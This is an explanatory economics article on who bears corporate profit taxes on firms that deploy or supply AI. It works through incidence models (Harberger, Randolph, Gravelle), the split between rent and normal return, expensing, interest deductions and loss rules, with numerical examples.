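# Who pays when governments tax the profits of firms that use AI

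## What does it mean to say who pays a tax on profits?

A corporate income tax is a tax on company profits, which are what remains of revenue after deducting wages, interest, materials and other costs. The federal rate in the United States is a flat 21%. It applies to C corporations, the legal form that most of the largest American firms take. Partnerships and many smaller businesses pay no corporate tax, because the law treats their profits as the personal income of their owners. C corporations received about 60% of all business receipts in 2015, according to *The incidence of the corporate tax* (Toder, 2023).

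A company has no living standard of its own, so a tax on its profits ends up lowering some people's incomes or raising the prices people pay. Tax scholars agree on this, but they have argued for more than sixty years about who loses and how much. They call the subject tax incidence.

The question is pressing in 2026 because profits are high, firms are spending heavily on AI, and corporate tax payments are shrinking. Faler (2026), in *Corporate Tax Payments Plunge As AI Feasts on New Incentives* for Politico, reported that payments had fallen 25%, or $96 billion, after a 15% fall the year before. Much of the drop comes from a 2025 law that lets firms deduct the whole cost of equipment in the year they buy it, though the end of a one-time charge on overseas profits and a round of tariff refunds also make the figures harder to interpret. *After Two Rounds of Trump Tax Cuts* (2026), from the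 Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy, found that 706 large corporations paid 10.4% on $1.88 trillion of US profits in 2025, less than half the rate set by law. Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, expect much of the gain from AI to go to owners of capital, whose income is already taxed more lightly than wages. The November 2026 midterm elections shifted control of Congress. Colgren (2026), in *2026 Midterm Elections Shift Control of Congress, Reshaping Tax Policy Outlook*, sees more room for targeted bipartisan measures than for a sweeping tax bill, and President Trump keeps his veto.

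### The legal duty and the real loss

The statutory incidence of a tax is on whoever must by law send it to the government. Its economic incidence is on those whose real income falls because of the tax, after prices, wages and returns have adjusted. Those who bear the tax can be entirely different from those who send it.

The payroll tax is the standard example of how the legal duty to pay a tax doesn't determine who bears it. American law makes employers and employees each responsible for half of the tax, yet most economists think workers bear most of a general payroll tax. Toder explains this by comparing how easily each side can avoid the tax. Employers can hire fewer people and use more machinery, but few workers can afford to stop working. If the government taxed wages in only one industry, workers there could take similar jobs in untaxed industries. They wouldn't accept lower pay, so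 the employers or their customers would bear the tax.

The legal duty to pay a profits tax falls on the company and so, indirectly, on its owners, but four groups can end up bearing the cost. Shareholders lose if after-tax profits fall, which cuts dividends and the value of their shares. Workers lose if the company and others like it buy less equipment, because people with less equipment produce less and employers then pay them less. Wages can also fall at firms that owe no corporate tax, since they hire from the same labour market. Customers lose if companies raise prices. Landowners lose if companies build less and bid less for sites, and they tend to bear some of the tax because land can't move to another country or another use as easily as money can. Many people belong to more than one group, such as a warehouse worker whose pension fund owns shares in the warehouse company.

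Who bears the tax also changes over time. On the day after a rate rise, the company already owns its machines and has agreed its wages and prices, so shareholders bear nearly all of the increase. The other groups begin to bear some of it over the following years, as investment responds. Auerbach (2005), in *Who Bears the Corporate Tax?*, argues that shareholders still bear some of the burden in the long run, partly because they cannot pass on the tax on one kind of profit.

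### Normal return and rent

A company's profit has two components, and tax affects them very differently. One is the normal return, the lowest return that makes an investment worth undertaking, given its risk. *The Incidence and Distributional Effects of the Corporate Income Tax* (Gale and Thorpe, 2024) treats it as the return on a safe asset, such as a government bond, plus a reward for bearing risk. If a company offers less, investors put their money somewhere else, so the normal return is a cost of staying in business, although accountants record it as profit.

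Economists use "rent" or "excess return" to mean whatever the company earns above the normal return. Rent usually comes from something that competitors can't easily copy, such as a patent, a brand, unusual know-how or a monopoly, but it can also come from luck.

Suppose a firm owns $1,000m of equipment that lasts indefinitely. Its investors could earn 8% a year elsewhere at similar risk, so they require $80m a year from this firm after tax. The firm makes a profit of $200m a year before tax, of which $80m is the normal return and $120m is rent. Suppose also that the firm cannot deduct the cost of the equipment, and that the government raises the tax rate on profits from 21% to 28%.

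| | At 21% | At 28% | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax on the normal return ($80m) | $16.8m | $22.4m | +$5.6m |
| Tax on the rent ($120m) | $25.2m | $33.6m | +$8.4m |
| Total tax | $42.0m | $56.0m | +$14.0m |
| Profit left for investors | $158.0m | $144.0m | −$14.0m |

After the tax rise, the firm still keeps $144m on $1,000m of equipment, a return of 14.4%. Its investors would accept 8%, so nobody will shut it down, and the rise seems at first to hurt only the shareholders.

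But whether the firm grows depends on the return from each new investment, not on its average return, and later investments are generally less profitable than earlier ones. Suppose the firm is considering a $100m extension that would earn $10.5m a year before tax. At a 21% tax rate it would keep $8.3m, a little more than the $8m its investors require, so it would build. At 28% it would keep $7.6m, so it wouldn't build, even though the rest of the business is doing very well.

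Economists describe this with the user cost of capital, the pre-tax return an investment must earn to satisfy its investors after tax. For a firm with no deduction for its equipment, the formula is the required return divided by one minus the tax rate. That gives 8% ÷ 0.79, or 10.1%, at the old rate and 8% ÷ 0.72, or 11.1%, at the new one. Projects that would earn between 10.1% and 11.1% were worth doing before the rise but not after it. The example firm's accounts include the $5.6m of extra tax on the normal return, but not the lost investment, which is the channel through which a profits tax can lower wages. Lost investment can also make the total burden larger than the revenue, since the Treasury collects nothing from an extension that the firm never builds. An incidence share, the fraction of the burden that one group bears, is therefore a share of all the losses, not just of the tax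 collected.

If the tax instead fell on rent alone, the firm could subtract the 8% its investors require before working out the tax. The extension would earn $10.5m, of which $8m would be exempt, and the tax would be 28% of the remaining $2.5m, or $0.7m. The firm would keep $9.8m, so it would build. It would still build at a tax rate of 50% or 90%, because the tax can never push the return below 8%. The same reasoning applies to prices and hiring, because the plan that earns the most rent before tax also leaves the most after the government takes a fixed percentage. In Gordon and Patel's words, "taxing a true windfall leaves the investment behind it intact". A firm that gains nothing by changing its behaviour cannot pass the tax on to its customers or landlords, so whoever was receiving the rent bears the loss.

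### How much turns on the split

The division of the $14m into $5.6m of tax on normal returns and $8.4m of tax on rent can therefore change the answer a good deal. The Tax Policy Center, a research group run jointly by the Urban Institute and the Brookings Institution, has a model of American households. According to Gale and Thorpe, the model assigns all the tax on rent to shareholders and splits the tax on normal returns equally between all workers and all owners of capital. On that convention, shareholders bear $8.4m of the example firm's extra tax, capital owners in general bear $2.8m, and workers bear the other $2.8m, an incidence share of 20%.

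A second firm makes the same $200m profit with $2,500m of equipment. Its investors require a return of 8%, or $200m, so it earns no rent. The rate rise costs it the same $14m, and under the same convention workers bear half of that, $7m. A third firm earns $200m of pure rent on almost no equipment. It pays the same tax as the other two, but workers bear almost none of the increase.

The Tax Policy Center assumes that rent makes up 60% of the overall corporate tax base, the same share as in the example firm. Its convention is a modelling choice, and parts of it are open to dispute. It leaves out customers, and its equal division of the tax on normal returns is a compromise between studies that disagree widely. If firms pay some of their rent to employees in higher wages or bonuses, as Gale and Thorpe argue they do, part of the $8.4m also falls on workers.

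### Profit that only looks like rent

The claim that a tax on rent does not harm investment has a more basic problem. Some profit looks like rent only because it is observed after the investment has been made.

Suppose ten firms each spend $50m trying to invent the same product. One succeeds and gets a patent worth $500m, and the other nine get nothing. Together the firms spent $500m and received $500m, and each had a one in ten chance of winning, so the prize was just big enough to make the race worth entering. Most of the winner's tenfold return would probably look like rent to anyone who ignored the other nine firms. Profit of this kind is a quasi-rent. It looks like rent once the firms have invested, but they would not have invested without the chance of earning it.

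If the government takes 28% of the prize and allows no relief for research costs, the winner keeps $360m and each entrant's chance is worth $36m. No firm would spend $50m on that. The tax does nothing to the patent that already exists, but it may well prevent the next one. (Relief for the costs, including those of the losers, would soften this a great deal.)

Gale and Thorpe put the gains from successful patents in this category, because the firms had first spent heavily on research. Toder follows the usual assumption that the assets behind leading corporations' rents are fixed for a considerable time, so a tax on the rents doesn't change behaviour. But he thinks it is "probably an overstatement" to say the tax has no effect in the long run, since part of today's rent is a reward for past entrepreneurship. The size of that effect depends on how far ahead founders and investors look when they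 decide, and on how much tax they expect to pay if they succeed. This is a natural concern with AI, because developers spend large sums training a model before anyone knows whether it will sell.

### Firms that use AI and firms that sell it

Two kinds of company make money from AI. An AI-deploying firm, such as an insurer that processes claims with a language model, uses AI in its own business, whether or not it builds AI. An AI supplier sells chips, computing capacity or AI models to others. Some companies do both, such as Microsoft, which sells computing capacity and uses AI in its own offices.

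A profits tax reaches both firms that use AI and firms that supply it, without taxing the same dollar of profit twice. Suppose an AI system saves an insurer $50m a year and the insurer pays a cloud company $30m a year to use it. The insurer can deduct the fee, so its taxable profit rises by $20m. The cloud company counts the fee as revenue and pays tax on what remains after its own costs. If the cloud company has little competition and raises the fee to $45m, most of the insurer's gain shifts to the cloud company, where the government taxes it. The combined profit is the same, but its composition may have changed, because the cloud company needs costly data centres to earn its share, while the insurer may have bought hardly any equipment. An estimate of incidence for one kind of firm therefore can't be assumed to hold for the other.

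Most taxes aimed specifically at AI would work differently, because each needs a particular payer at a particular point in the chain. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) includes a "who pays" line for each group of options, naming payers such as chip importers, data centre operators, enterprise users and employers. These lines describe only statutory incidence. For example, employers are listed under automation taxes, but that doesn't show whether they would recover the money through lower wages or higher prices.

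A profits tax also avoids a problem of definition. Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* includes the complaint that nobody can settle what counts as one robot or one token, the small unit of text that AI companies use to meter their models. Tax authorities already have rules for measuring profit. But a corporate tax return has no separate line for profit from AI, so a higher general rate would apply equally to that profit, to the insurer's ordinary business, and to companies that have never used AI.

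## What do models of the whole economy predict?

A higher corporate tax rate would affect thousands of companies at once and change wages, prices and returns on investment across the economy. A study of one firm can't capture those changes, so economists use general equilibrium models. These models describe every market in a simplified economy with a set of equations, which economists solve to find the wages, prices and returns at which supply equals demand in every market.

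Economists adopted models of the whole economy partly because early statistical studies of the corporate tax gave conflicting results. In 1963 Krzyzaniak and Musgrave compared profit rates with tax rates and concluded that companies passed more than 100% of the tax on to customers in the short run. Some later studies confirmed this and others contradicted it. According to Gravelle's *Corporate Tax Incidence* (2010), a survey for the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), researchers then largely gave up on the statistical approach and took up a model that Arnold Harberger had published in 1962.

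### An economy with closed borders

Harberger (1962), in *The Incidence of the Corporation Income Tax*, divided the United States economy into a corporate sector, which pays the tax, and a noncorporate sector, including farming and housing, which does not. He assumed that the total amounts of capital and labour are fixed, that both move freely between the sectors, and that there is no foreign trade or investment. He also assumed full competition, so all profit is the normal return on capital and none is rent. The corporate tax is therefore an extra tax on income from capital in the corporate sector.

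In an invented example, an economy has $3,500bn of capital, $1,500bn of it in corporations, and all the capital earns 10% a year. Each year corporations sell $600bn of goods and pay three-quarters of that to workers. Noncorporate businesses sell $400bn and pay half to workers, because they include housing, which relies heavily on capital. The government then puts a 20% tax on income from corporate capital and spends the revenue the same way consumers do.

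| | Before the tax | After the tax |
|---|---|---|
| Capital in corporations | $1,500bn | $1,312.5bn |
| Capital in noncorporate businesses | $2,000bn | $2,187.5bn |
| Return on corporate capital before tax | 10% | 11.4% |
| Return on all capital after tax | 10% | 9.1% |
| Total wages | $650bn | $650bn |
| Capital income after tax | $350bn | $320bn |
| Tax revenue | – | $30bn |

At first, corporate investors earn 8% after tax while other investors still earn 10%. So investors let corporate machinery wear out and put their money into houses and farms. As capital becomes scarcer in corporations, its pre-tax return there rises, while the growing supply of capital elsewhere lowers the return. Capital stops moving when $187.5bn has shifted and investors earn 9.1% after tax in both sectors.

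Owners of capital now receive $30bn a year less, which is exactly what the tax collects. Auerbach emphasizes that this loss spreads beyond shareholders. A landlord who owns no shares loses the same fraction of her return as a shareholder does, because money leaving the corporate sector has pushed down the return on housing.

Wages do not change because two effects cancel out. The output effect pushes wages down. Corporate goods rise in price by 3.4%, so customers buy fewer of them and corporations need fewer workers and less capital. Noncorporate businesses employ fewer workers for each dollar of capital than corporations do, so they can absorb the displaced workers only at lower pay. The factor-substitution effect pushes wages up, because corporations replace capital, which the government now taxes, with labour, on which taxes have not risen. The capital they no longer use earns a lower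 return elsewhere.

The example uses Cobb-Douglas functions, a standard form in which firms always spend the same fraction of revenue on wages and consumers always divide their spending in the same proportions. Corporations therefore still take in $600bn and pay $450bn of it to workers. The jobs they cut because they sell less exactly match the jobs they add by replacing machines with workers. No worker changes sector and total wages stay the same, so only the owners of capital bear the tax. Consumers as a group are barely affected, because noncorporate goods become 4.4% cheaper and the cost of living rises by only about 0.2%.

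Harberger also solved the general case, which Jiang (2022), in *Overview of tax incidence and Harberger 1962*, derives equation by equation. For a small tax of T per dollar of corporate capital, the return to capital changes, relative to wages, as follows:

```
output effect O       = E × fK × (k − l)
substitution effect F = SX × (fL × k + fK × l)

change in return = T × (O + F) ÷ [E × (gK − fK) × (k − l) − SY − F]
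```

Here k is the corporate sector's capital divided by the noncorporate sector's, and l is the same ratio for labour. Capital receives a fraction fK of corporate revenue and labour receives a fraction fL, while capital receives a fraction gK of noncorporate revenue. E measures how sharply customers cut their purchases of corporate goods when the relative price of those goods rises. SX and SY measure how readily firms in the corporate and noncorporate sectors, respectively, swap capital for labour. E, SX and SY are all negative.

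The invented economy has k = 0.75, l = 2.25, E = −0.4 and SX = SY = −1. These values give an output effect of +0.15 and a substitution effect of −1.125, and the return falls by 0.43T. Corporations hold 43% of the capital, so a loss of 0.43T on every dollar of capital in the country equals the whole tax. *A Decomposition of the Harberger Expression for Tax Incidence* (Hatta and Haltiwanger, 1982) found a similar balance between the two effects using Harberger's own figures for the United States. Substitution explained 115% of the change in the return, and the output effect slightly offset it.

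Capital owners bear exactly the whole tax whenever firms in both sectors can swap capital for labour as easily as customers can swap corporate for noncorporate goods, and Cobb-Douglas is only one such case. If noncorporate firms find it hard to use more capital, the return to capital must fall further before they will do so, and capital owners lose more than the tax collects. If those firms can use more capital very easily, workers and capital owners lose in proportion to their incomes. Gravelle describes capital owners bearing 100% of the tax as the central tendency of Harberger's estimates, not an extreme.

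Capital owners also bore the tax in later models of an economy closed to trade and foreign investment. One of these models used twelve sectors instead of two and gave much the same answer. *The Incidence and Efficiency Costs of Corporate Taxation* (Gravelle and Kotlikoff 1987) dropped the assumption that corporations and other businesses never make the same product. (This is Jane Gravelle; the CBO survey is by Jennifer Gravelle.) Capital owners still bore the tax, although the economic waste was much larger.

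### A small country with open borders

In Harberger's model, investors can move their money out of the corporate sector but not out of the country. Suppose instead that they can always earn 8% after tax abroad, and that the country is too small to affect that return.

In an economy that again has the Cobb-Douglas form, with capital receiving 0.3 of output and workers 0.7, output per worker is proportional to capital per worker raised to the power 0.3. The pre-tax return on the last dollar of capital is proportional to capital per worker raised to the power −0.7, so it falls as capital grows. Investors stay only if they earn 8% after tax. With no expensing, that again takes 10.1% before tax when they keep 79% of profit and 11.1% when they keep 72%. Capital per worker must fall until capital earns the higher return, which happens at (0.72 ÷ 0.79) raised to the power 1 ÷ 0.7, or 0.876 of its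 old level, a drop of about 12%. Wages move with output per worker, which falls to 0.876 raised to the power 0.3, or 0.961 of its old level, so pay falls by about 4%.

| For an economy that starts with output of $100 | At 21% | At 28% | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | $100.0 | $96.1 | −$3.9 |
| Wages | $70.0 | $67.3 | −$2.7 |
| Tax revenue | $6.3 | $8.1 | +$1.8 |
| After-tax capital income earned at home | $23.7 | $20.8 | −$2.9 |
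| After-tax capital income earned abroad on the capital that left | – | $2.9 | +$2.9 |

Capital owners lose nothing because they earn as much abroad as they did at home. Workers can't move abroad with the capital, so they lose $2.7, about $1.50 for every extra dollar of revenue. If no capital could leave the country, wages would stay at $70 and capital owners would lose $2.1, the whole of the extra tax.

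The 4% is probably too high for a real country. The calculation taxes all capital, including houses and partnerships that owe no corporate tax, and it assumes firms cannot expense investment, which would remove much of the rise in the user cost. It also leaves out the transition, which is slow because companies mostly shed capital by not replacing what wears out. Existing capital is hard to convert to other uses, and Auerbach gives the example of turning a nuclear power plant into a tractor. A worker near retirement might therefore see little of the loss.

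### Country size, capital mobility and foreign goods

The United States is large enough to affect returns on capital abroad. If it held 30% of the world's capital and 12% of that moved abroad, the rest of the world would have about 5% more capital, and returns there would fall. Lower returns would discourage some of the outflow and spread part of the loss to capital owners everywhere.

*International Burdens of the Corporate Income Tax* (Randolph 2006), written for the CBO, models a world with two countries and five sectors. The United States produces 30% of world output, and capital moves freely between countries but workers can't move. The model adds a US tax that would raise the corporate cost of capital by 6.25% if nobody responded. The tax reduces the American capital stock by 2% and increases the rest of the world's by 0.85%. The return to investors falls by about 1.2% everywhere, so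 the cost of capital for American corporations ends up 5.0% higher than before.

Wages adjust through the corporations that sell at a fixed world price. In that sector, capital accounts for 18% of costs and labour for 82%. The companies can't raise their prices, so a 5.0% rise in the cost of capital has to come out of pay: 5.0 × 18 ÷ 82 gives a wage cut of 1.1%. The cut then spreads through the labour market to hospitals, shops and everyone else. (The model has only one kind of worker, which helps it spread.)

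For each dollar of revenue, American workers lose 74 cents and American capital owners lose 32 cents, while landowners gain about 2 cents. The total exceeds a dollar because the tax also wastes some output. Abroad, capital owners lose 72 cents and workers gain 71 cents, since foreign workers have more capital to work with. Worldwide, capital owners bear about 105% of the tax and workers 2%, much as in Harberger's closed economy.

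The split at home depends heavily on the size of the country. Randolph's results for domestic residents, as a percentage of the revenue, were:

| Country's share of world output | Burden on its workers | Burden on its capital owners |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 104% | 3% |
| 10% | 95% | 12% |
| 30% | 74% | 32% |
| 70% | 32% | 73% |
| Nearly 100% | 2% | 102% |

When capital moves freely, a country's own capital owners bear a share of the tax roughly equal to the country's share of world output. But investors may not move money that freely. Countries that save more also tend to invest more at home, which would be odd if savers sent their money wherever the return was highest. Randolph reports that newer work has weakened this finding but has not settled how mobile capital is in the long run.

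The burden also depends on how easily foreign goods can replace American ones. If buyers abroad have no close substitute for an American product, its makers can recover some of the tax by charging more, so foreigners pay part of it, as they would with a tax on exports. Gravelle and Smetters, in *Who Bears the Burden of the Corporate Tax in The Open Economy?*, varied both this and how readily capital moves between countries, for a country with about 30% of the world market. They expressed both as elasticities, which measure how strongly people respond to changes in prices or returns. A capital elasticity of 3, for example, means that a 1% change in relative returns shifts the ratio of home to foreign investment by 3%. Each cell below gives the burden on domestic workers, then on domestic capital owners.

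| How easily foreign goods replace domestic ones | Capital elasticity 0.1 | Capital elasticity 3 | Capital elasticity 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly (elasticity 1) | −3% / 90% | 5% / 70% | 21% / 38% |
| Moderately (elasticity 3) | 3% / 92% | 21% / 72% | 55% / 36% |
| Almost perfectly (elasticity 100) | 6% / 93% | 28% / 73% | 73% / 35% |

Workers bear more than half of the tax only when capital moves almost without friction and foreign goods are at least fairly good substitutes. In the top right cell, where capital moves freely but goods are poor substitutes, foreigners bear a net 49% of the tax.

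Randolph disputes how much the substitution between goods matters. In his model, some corporations make products with perfect foreign substitutes, and those corporations are enough to set wages for the whole country, whatever happens in other industries. Jane Gravelle and Smetters do not include such a sector and use an average degree of substitution across all traded goods. So a good part of the gap between 74% and 21% depends on whether America has a sizable group of companies that must accept the world price. Randolph cites a trade study that put the average elasticity across industries at 3.8, and he thinks the long-run figure is probably higher.

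Workers' share of the burden also depends on how much capital those price-taking companies use. It fell to 59% when Randolph assumed they were more labour-intensive, because a small pay cut can offset a small rise in capital costs, and rose to 91% when he assumed they were more capital-intensive.

### Where the 60/40 split comes from

Economists still quote an estimate from Gravelle's survey, published in 2013, that capital owners bear about 60% of the corporate tax and workers about 40%. The estimate comes from adjusting the results of four open-economy models to more realistic assumptions, not from observing a tax change.

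She began with the model by Jane Gravelle and Smetters, setting both elasticities at 3, a value she considered consistent with research on trade and investment. Workers then bore 27% of the tax and capital owners 67%, if firms could swap capital for labour fairly easily. The evidence suggested that firms could do so less easily, and correcting for this changed the shares to 33% and 62%. Next she took Randolph's estimate that capital owners bear 32.5% and raised it to about 60%, using another model's estimate of how much their burden grows when capital is less mobile. Finally, she adjusted Randolph's results to allow for goods that are imperfect substitutes, which left workers with 48%.

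She acknowledges that these methods are rough. The 40% figure falls between results of 33% and 48%, and the elasticities are only loosely estimated, with estimates for substitution between goods ranging from 0.14 to 6.9. The CBO uses a different split, assigning 75% of the tax to capital owners and 25% to workers, according to *Capitalists, Workers and Landlords* (Gstrein, Neumeier and colleagues, 2025).

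Gravelle also doubted that the 60/40 split should apply to the whole tax. Open-economy models assume that only one country taxes corporations, or that only one changes its rate. But many countries tax corporate profits, and capital can't avoid the tax by moving if every country charges it. She proposed assigning the worldwide average rate entirely to capital owners and using the 60/40 split only for the difference between a country's rate and the average. In 2008 the American rate, including state taxes, was 39.25%, and the size-weighted average for rich countries was 33.4%, so by her method capital owners bore 94% of the American tax. Those rates are out of date, but the burden of the existing tax and the burden of a rise from 21% to 28% can still be split differently. If other governments left their rates alone, the 60/40 split would apply to all seven points of the rise, because all seven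 would widen the gap with the rest of the world.

### Harberger's later view

Harberger also built an open-economy version of his own model. In 1995 he estimated that American workers would bear between 2 and 2½ times the full burden of the tax. Randolph attributed most of that number to Harberger's measure of the loss, which counted the fall in wages but not the fall in the prices of things that workers buy, such as housing and local services. Including those prices cut the burden on workers from 200% to 133% in a very small economy, and to 87% in one with three-eighths of the world's output.

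Harberger's later papers did take prices into account. One from 2008 put workers' share of the burden at 130% if foreign and domestic goods are perfect substitutes, and at 96% if they differ somewhat. Gravelle attributes the gap between 130% and the 73% of similar models to Harberger's assumption that manufacturing is more capital-intensive than the noncorporate sector. Under that assumption, the tax is large relative to manufacturing's wage bill, so pay there has to fall sharply, and the pay cut then spreads to all workers. Gravelle doubts the assumption because the noncorporate sector includes the huge stock of owner-occupied houses.

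Salmon (2025), in *Who Really Pays?*, a brief for the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research group, writes that Harberger "reversed" his claim that capital owners bear the tax. Salmon quotes a passage from Harberger (2008), *The Incidence of the Corporation Income Tax Revisited*, which says that a change in the rate must show up "in the wages of labor and in the prices of non-tradable goods". This is a fair account of Harberger's view of an open economy, but in his other 2008 paper he called the choice between an open and a closed economy "a matter of scenarios, not of reality". He still expected his 1962 answer, that capital owners bear the tax, to hold if all countries raised their rates together, but he favored the open-economy model for a country acting alone.

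In *Arnold Harberger's famous 1962 article*, a blog post, the tax scholar Daniel Shaviro (2015) is more sceptical of the later work. He finds it plausible that workers bear the tax when capital is mobile. But he thinks Harberger may have lost sight of how much depends on differences between businesses and in how governments tax them, which Harberger had emphasised in 1962. Shaviro expects the uncertainty to remain without a convincing model of those differences, which may be out of reach.

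### Rents, bargaining and differences between firms

All these models assume that companies earn only the normal return. Under that assumption, a tax on capital income can only discourage investment, so the models aren't useful for analyzing the part of a profits tax that falls on rent. In the earlier example of a firm that pays $14m more when the rate rises to 28%, only $5.6m of the increase is tax on the normal return. If the 40% for workers applies only to that portion, they bear $2.2m, or 16% of the total. Toder notes that analysts have assigned a larger share of the tax to workers as capital has become more mobile, and a larger share to capital owners as profits from intangible assets, which don't depend on where a company puts its buildings, have grown.

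In these models, supply and demand alone determine wages, so companies do not share their rent with employees. *Rethinking the Corporate Income Tax* (Gale and Thorpe 2022) describes a model in which pay equals the market wage plus a share of the rent that depends on workers' bargaining power. A tax on rents leaves less to divide, so pay falls even if investment and output do not change. Workers with more bargaining power therefore earn more but also bear more of the tax. Pay could fall within a single pay round, whereas the wage cuts in Randolph's model happen only after the capital stock shrinks.

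The standard models also leave out debt. Companies can deduct the interest they pay, so a higher tax rate makes borrowing more attractive to them and can push up interest rates. Foreign lenders may then lend more to American companies. Gravelle cites simulations of a different tax reform in which capital flowed into the United States on balance even though taxes on capital rose, a result that the assumptions of the standard models rule out.

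Land gets little attention too. In Randolph's model, only farming uses land. Farming pays no corporate tax and benefits from cheaper labour and capital, so landowners gain. Gstrein and colleagues argue that leaving out the land under offices, shops and factories overstates the burden on everyone else.

The models treat all companies within a sector as identical, so a higher tax rate raises the cost of investing by the same percentage for each. In practice, the same rate would affect investment very differently at an AI supplier filling data centres with chips and at a software company that owns little more than laptops. Economists have begun to write models in which firms differ. The older models also treat capital as equipment that makes workers more productive, so less capital means lower pay. That may not hold where AI performs the workers' tasks itself.

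## Which profits does a corporate tax reach when investment is deducted at once?

How much a higher tax rate discourages investment depends on how quickly companies can deduct what they spend. In the example, the firm could never deduct the cost of its $1,000m of equipment, which was a simplification. American companies can now deduct the whole cost of most equipment in the year they buy it, so the tax no longer falls on the normal return from that equipment. In the models, the tax on the normal return is the part of the burden that passes to workers.

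### The user cost with deductions

A deduction is worth more today than in ten years because the company can invest the tax it saves. Economists write λ for the present value, or worth today, of the deductions from each dollar of investment. If a company deducts the $100 cost of servers in five equal yearly instalments, the first at once, and its investors require an 8% annual return, the deductions are worth $86 today, so λ is 0.86.

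If the tax rate is τ, the deductions save the company λτ in tax for each dollar it spends, so its investors really put in 1 − λτ. If the equipment earns u a year before tax, they keep u(1 − τ). The investment is just worth making when that equals the required return, r, on the money they put in. Rearranging gives the user cost of capital:

```
u = r × (1 − λτ) ÷ (1 − τ)
```

Equipment that wears out must also earn enough to replace itself, which adds the yearly rate of wear to r. For long-lasting equipment and an 8% required return, the formula gives these results:

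| How the company deducts the cost | λ | User cost at 21% | User cost at 28% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 10.1% | 11.1% |
| Over 39 years | 0.33 | 9.4% | 10.1% |
| Over 5 years | 0.86 | 8.3% | 8.4% |
| At once (expensing) | 1 | 8.0% | 8.0% |

When λ is 1, the top and bottom of the fraction are equal, so the tax rate cancels out. The government in effect becomes a silent partner that puts up 28% of the money by giving up tax and then takes 28% of the profit. The company's investors earn the same percentage on their smaller stake as they would have earned on the whole project without tax.

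### The example firm under expensing

Suppose the example firm buys its $1,000m of equipment today and deducts all of it.

| | At 21% | At 28% |
|---|---|---|
| Tax saved by the deduction | $210m | $280m |
| Money the investors put in | $790m | $720m |
| Profit they keep each year | $158.0m | $144.0m |
| 8% return on the money they put in | $63.2m | $57.6m |
| Rent they keep each year | $94.8m | $86.4m |

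The rate rise costs the investors $8.4m a year, all of it from rent. The firm now goes ahead with the $100m extension it abandoned at 28%, because its investors put in $72m and keep $7.6m a year, a return of 10.5%.

The firm loses more if it bought and deducted its equipment before the rise. The deduction saved it 21 cents of tax per dollar spent, but it now pays 28 cents on each dollar of profit, so the rise costs it the full $14m a year. The additional $5.6m a year is worth $70m today, which equals the extra tax relief the firm would have had if it had bought after the rise. Shareholders bear this loss because the equipment is already in place and the user cost of the next machine is still 8%.

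That reasoning holds only if companies don't expect the rise. A company that deducts an investment at 21% and expects to pay 28% from then on needs a return of 8% × 0.79 ÷ 0.72, or 8.8%. If Congress announced a rise a year ahead, some companies would delay purchases until they could deduct them at the higher rate.

Furno (2026), in *The Macroeconomic Effects of Corporate Tax Reforms*, uses the same logic to explain why two American tax cuts had such different results. After the 2017 cut, from 35% to 21%, companies paid out much more to shareholders, while economy-wide investment and output rose only modestly above pre-reform forecasts. After the Kennedy cuts of the early 1960s, investment and output rose strongly and payouts did not. Companies in the 1960s deducted their equipment slowly, so the lower rate made new investment much more attractive. By 2017 they could already deduct half the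 cost of most equipment at once. If they deducted the other half over five years, λ was about 0.93 and, by the formula, the 2017 rate cut lowered the user cost only from 8.3% to 8.1%, so companies paid the tax savings to shareholders instead of investing them.

In Furno's model, the Kennedy cuts raised output about four times as much as the 2017 cut for each dollar of lost revenue. This ratio is rough because the model ignores foreign trade and investment and the data for the 1960s are thin. Fast deductions explain only part of the difference. Businesses that owe no corporate tax produced about 40% of output in 2017, against 25% in the early 1960s, so a corporate rate cut now applies to less of the economy. Furno studies cuts, but by the same mechanism a rate increase under expensing should take money from shareholders and have little effect on investment. Furno also shows that a tax with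 full expensing can still raise revenue in the long run. Each year the government gives up tax on new investment and collects it on the profit from older investment, so it gains revenue as long as that profit exceeds new investment.

### Borrowed money

Companies can also deduct the interest they pay. Suppose a company can borrow at 8% to build a $100m data centre, all of it equipment, that will earn $7m a year. Without any tax it wouldn't build, because the interest would be $8m a year. At a 21% tax rate, expensing saves the company $21m, so it needs to borrow only $79m. The interest is then $6.3m a year, leaving $0.7m of taxable profit and a tax bill of $0.1m. The company makes about $0.5m a year without putting in any money of its own, and the Treasury gives up $21m at the start and receives $0.1m a year.

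When a company borrows everything and expenses everything, the user cost is r(1 − τ), which is 6.3% at a 21% rate and 5.8% at 28%. The tax has turned into a subsidy, and raising the rate makes the subsidy larger. In the models where pay depends on the stock of equipment, a higher rate would then raise wages. Few companies borrow the whole cost, but with half the money borrowed the user cost still falls slightly, from 7.2% to 6.9%. (Some lenders owe tax on the interest, which claws part of this back. Pension funds and many foreign lenders don't.)

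Brookings' *The tax code already has an AI policy* argues that this subsidy encourages companies to build AI data centres with debt, which adds to financial risk. Wamhoff, Hughes and Frankel (2026) write in *How Federal Tax Policy Can Address AI*, a brief from the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy, that even many supporters of expensing see a potential tax shelter in combining it with nearly unlimited interest deductions.

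### Losses and pay for risk

Expensing only works as the formula describes if the company has profit to deduct the cost from. An American company can carry a loss forward to later years, but the loss earns no interest and can cancel at most 80% of a later year's profit. If a company has to wait five years to use a deduction, λ falls to 0.68 and the user cost is 8.7% at a 21% rate and 9.0% at 28%. OpenAI and Anthropic were not profitable as of October 2026, according to Ramzanali, so a higher rate would raise their cost of buying equipment while hardly changing it for Microsoft or Alphabet. OpenAI and Anthropic can avoid part of the problem by renting computing capacity from profitable companies, which take the deduction themselves and may pass on some of the tax saving in lower fees.

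Unequal treatment matters even more when most attempts fail. In the earlier patent race, ten firms each spent $50m for a one in ten chance of a $500m patent. If a 28% tax gives every firm immediate relief, win or lose, each gets back $14m and so spends $36m. Its chance of the after-tax prize is also worth $36m, so it still breaks even on average. If only the winner can use its deduction, the winner keeps $374m after tax. Each firm's chance of winning is then worth $37.4m, so no firm would spend $50m to enter. A large company that ran all ten projects would get relief for all of them, because it could deduct the cost of the nine failures from its other profits.

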